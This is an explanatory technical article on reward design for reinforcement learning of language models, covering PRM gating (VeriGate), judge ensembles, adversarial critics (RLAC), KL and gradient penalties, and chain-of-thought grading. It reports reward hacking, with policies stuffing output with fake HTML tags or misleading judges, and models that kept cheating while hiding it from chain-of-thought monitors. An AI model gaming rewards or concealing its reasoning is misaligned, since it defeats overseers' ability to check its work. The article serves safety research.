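On problems with a known answer, an exact checker gives no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, which often happens on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of eight fail 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

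VeriGate uses a PRM's step scores to set the reward only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the exact checker alone sets the reward, as in ordinary GRPO. As in *DeepSeekMath*, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, but VeriGate normalizes these sums across the group rather than the individual step scores.

The table compares this with other ways of using the same PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Each figure is the average of the paper's results on six mathematics benchmarks.

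| Reward | 1.5B policy (%) | 7B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Exact checker, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | – |
| PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| PRM score for the whole solution, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7 | – |
| PRM credit for each step, on every problem | 21.7 | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The smaller policy ended at 31.2% on GSM8K when the PRM's score was its whole reward, compared with 71.1% for the policy trained with the exact checker. The larger policy lost only about one point on average, so using a PRM alone does not always cause a collapse.

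Most of the protection comes from restricting the PRM to groups where all answers are wrong. With that restriction, the whole-solution score went from the worst reward in the table to one of the better ones, and giving credit for individual steps added only 1.1 points. But Dr. GRPO did almost as well without a PRM, so the experiment is good evidence that the restriction prevents damage and much weaker evidence that the PRM helps.

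The abstract reports that average accuracy improved by about 20% and 12% over GRPO. These figures match the average of the relative gains on each benchmark, while average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 12% is due to an increase from 6.67% to 10% on the 2024 AIME, which is one more correct answer out of 30.

VeriGate also relies on the PRM where PRM scores are least reliable, in groups where every rollout is wrong. These groups come mostly from hard problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets. In all-wrong groups, the scores can only determine which failed attempts training reinforces.

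Summing step scores also rewards extra steps, and normalizing the sums does not prevent this. Suppose the PRM scores every step 0.5 in two failed solutions, one with two steps and the other with four. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so the credits are 1.0 and 0.5 in the short solution and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in the long one. After normalization, the long solution's first step gets an advantage of +1.72 and the short solution's first step gets −0.16, although the PRM rated both steps equally. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every credit leaves the advantages unchanged, but adding a constant to every step score changes them, because it raises the credits of early steps in long solutions the most.

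A second PRM, Math-Shepherd, also scored the responses to check for exploitation. The policy trained on the first PRM's score for the whole solution averaged 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This suggests that the VeriGate policy exploited its training PRM less, but it did not get more answers right (1.6%, compared with 1.7% for the other policy). Math-Shepherd also scores individual steps poorly, so the higher score it gave the VeriGate policy does not establish that the reasoning improved.

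Open-ended tasks have no stored answer to take priority. A developer can still have a program do the final computation and give the model only a simple reading task. In the access-control experiment, for example, Claude Haiku listed the features that an explanation cited.

### Combining judges

If several judges make different mistakes, a response that misleads one of them will often score badly with another. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose three judges give an exploitative response 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.01, while all four give an honest response 0.6. The exploitative response wins on the mean, 0.68 to 0.60, but loses on the minimum, 0.01 to 0.60.

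Taking the minimum of the judges' scores is one form of conservative aggregation, and subtracting a penalty that grows with their disagreement is another. Both increase the harm from false alarms, as does using the lowest step score.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested conservative aggregation in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. Conservative aggregation reduced exploitation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues, however, concluded in the same year that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The reward models in their ensembles shared some errors, and combining scores cannot correct an error that every model makes. Ensembles of models from separate pre-training runs worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in their later training.

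*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a more varied group of judges, made up of the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. The reward was smoother than with a single judge. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise.

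Averaging logarithms already penalizes disagreement more than an ordinary average does. In the example above, it gives the exploitative response the equivalent of a 0.29 score, compared with 0.60 for the honest one. The policy therefore probably found responses that most or all of the judges overrated. The experiment doesn't show whether taking the minimum would have worked better. Also, one of the judges was the policy itself, which changed during training.

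Combining judges makes exploitation harder at first because a response that exploits only one judge's errors earns less reward. Responses that exploit errors the judges share still earn the full reward, so training shifts the model towards them. The responses that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 show that strong models can share errors. A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing judges with different training data or giving them different evidence, but can't easily measure how much remains.

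### Updating the judge during training

The training data for a judge trained before reinforcement learning doesn't include the unusual responses that the policy later learns to write. The developer can collect those responses, label them and retrain the judge, as Shao and colleagues did between rounds of training their proof writer. But the new labels help only if their source rates those responses correctly. Liu and colleagues' policy learned to write misleading text that the reference model scored highly, so retraining the judge on the reference model's labels would have reinforced the error.

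Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train the judge continuously and get its labels from outside. For each biography, a model called the critic picks one claim that it expects to be false. A validator, FActScore, checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is true, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. The two models therefore have opposite aims:

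$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\kappa$ is the critic, $c$ is the claim the critic picks, and $R$ is 1 if the claim passes the check. The researchers update both models with DPO, using ten biographies per prompt and four claims per biography.

The reward changes as the critic improves. For the biography in which 40 of 50 claims are true, a critic that picks claims at random finds a false one 20% of the time, so the policy's expected reward is 0.8, the same as the biography's factual precision. A perfect critic always finds a false claim, so the reward is 0, as under the binary factuality reward. RLAC starts near the first case and moves towards the second. RLAC could also push the policy towards short answers, but the researchers fixed the length at four or eight sentences.

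The table compares several rewards on one task, in which Qwen3-4B writes eight-sentence biographies. FactTune-FS checks every claim with FActScore, and ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that scores the whole response.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 |
| FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
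| RLAC, critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| RLAC, random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

RLAC produced fewer false claims than FactTune-FS and used 48,000 checks instead of about 342,000. These counts exclude the compute used to train and run the critic. When the validator's verdicts were random, the policy didn't improve, so the method depends on the validator.

The benefit of updating the critic is less clear. Wu and colleagues regard the high precision achieved with a frozen critic as superficial because the policy wrote fewer facts. But compared with the untrained model, the policy made only 9% fewer true claims and 69% fewer false ones, a trade-off many users would accept.

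The critics' own accuracy is better evidence for updating the critic. By the end of training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic flagged as errors were true. About 82% of all the policy's claims were true in the final test, so the frozen critic did roughly as well as random selection. About 60% of the claims that the updated critic flagged were true, so about 40% were real errors. A frozen critic can apparently train a policy well for a while, then stop providing useful information.

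In a similar experiment on programming, the critic proposed test cases that a program might fail. The share of these test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% when the critic was frozen and stayed above 39% when it was updated. The policies scored 92.1% and 93.3% on HumanEval, a difference of two problems out of 164.

Updating the critic does not stop the policy from exploiting errors in the validator, FActScore. The critic receives no reward for flagging a false claim that FActScore accepts, so the policy can keep making such claims. If FActScore wrongly rejects obscure but true claims, the critic is rewarded for flagging them, and the policy learns to leave them out. The final results in the table also come from FActScore, so they would not reveal either problem.

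### Limiting the optimization

The KL penalty is the standard limit on how far a policy moves from its reference model, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and none stopped policies from exploiting the judges.

A penalty in that range may be too weak. If the starting model writes a type of exploitative response once in 10,000 samples, a policy that writes only responses of that type, with the same relative probabilities as the starting model, has a KL divergence of $\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 9.2. The penalty is 0.92 with $\beta = 0.1$ and less than 0.01 with $\beta = 0.001$. The judges of Liu and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 9, so a successful exploit could raise the score by much more than the penalty. (GRPO rescales the scores, so this comparison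 is only approximate.) A much larger $\beta$ would deter the exploit, but also real improvements that are equally rare in the starting model's output.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two remedies on GSM8K and found that the penalty worked better. A small judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored correctness from 1 to 5, given the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and response. Without either remedy, the policy learned to fill its output with brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early.

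A KL penalty and gradient regularization each prevented the worst of this. Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly small changes in the policy's weights affect the training objective. This favours policies whose reward does not depend on very precise weights. Gradient regularization gave higher final accuracy than the KL penalty, and it allowed a weaker judge to train the policy as well as a stronger judge did without it.

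The two studies differ in task, judge and algorithm settings, so comparing them doesn't show when a KL penalty will work. One plausible reason for the better result on GSM8K is that the policy could earn high scores by solving the problems, which required little change. It therefore had less to gain from changing enough to produce strings of tags than it would on a task where genuine attempts earn middling scores.

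Early stopping limits the damage only if the developer notices when quality begins to fall. An exact checker can show this where one exists, and the self-internalization gap may do so for policies trained on rubrics. In the GSM8K experiment, the gradient grew when exploitation began, which provides another warning without a second judge. However, the same paper cautions that gradient regularization could push the policy towards maxima of a faulty reward, and the size of the gradient would then be misleading.

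Developers can also evaluate checkpoints with judges that weren't used to train the policy. This reveals errors specific to the training judge. In the VeriGate experiment, a large gap between the two PRMs' scores revealed such errors. The method fails when the evaluating judge makes the same errors, as gpt-oss-120b did in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges. Reading a sample of responses at each checkpoint is slower but does not depend on a second judge.

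### What the judge reads

The small judge on GSM8K was given the correct answer and still gave high scores to wrong responses. It also read the policy's full response and reasoning, so the policy had many places to put text that influenced the score. A judge that reads only the last line of the response, as Su and colleagues' judge does, leaves the policy much less room to influence the score, but it cannot detect invalid reasoning.

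The choice matters most for the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Results with Rahman and colleagues' explaining PRM suggest that scoring this reasoning can make a policy more accurate, and methods such as FSPO and SSC-GRPO require such scoring.

But developers also read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which a monitor can detect more easily than cheating that the model never mentions. If a judge gives a low score to every rollout that states such an intention, the policy can raise its reward by not cheating or by not mentioning it. A rollout that cheats without saying so and passes the tests gets the same reward as an honest solution. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that under strong pressure from a judge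 that read the chain of thought, their models continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Milder pressure reduced cheating.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Another is that developers should tune graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. A developer can follow both if the graders detect exploitation from the model's actions and answers, while monitors whose verdicts don't affect the reward check its reasoning.

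OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally read the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and found evidence that it had not. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of that evidence. This is reassuring about those training runs, but deliberately grading every step of the reasoning would put more pressure on the chain of thought.

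Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes only one source of pressure. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It also finds that models with better pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Measures of this control and of unwritten reasoning are imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but the researchers expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

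The case for process rewards is strongest when the reasoning is the intended output, as in a proof, where every step must be valid and a judge has to read the steps to check them. The model can write a private chain of thought before a complete proof, and the judge can score the proof alone. This keeps much of the benefit of step scores, but it gives no credit for useful steps in attempts that never become a written solution. VeriGate uses its PRM on those attempts.

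The separation is also incomplete because the same weights produce both the chain of thought and the proof. If training rewards proofs that sound confident, the chain of thought may become more confident too, even though no judge scores it. A developer who hides the chain of thought from the judge therefore still has to test whether it remains informative. OpenAI states that it now evaluates this during training as well as before deployment.
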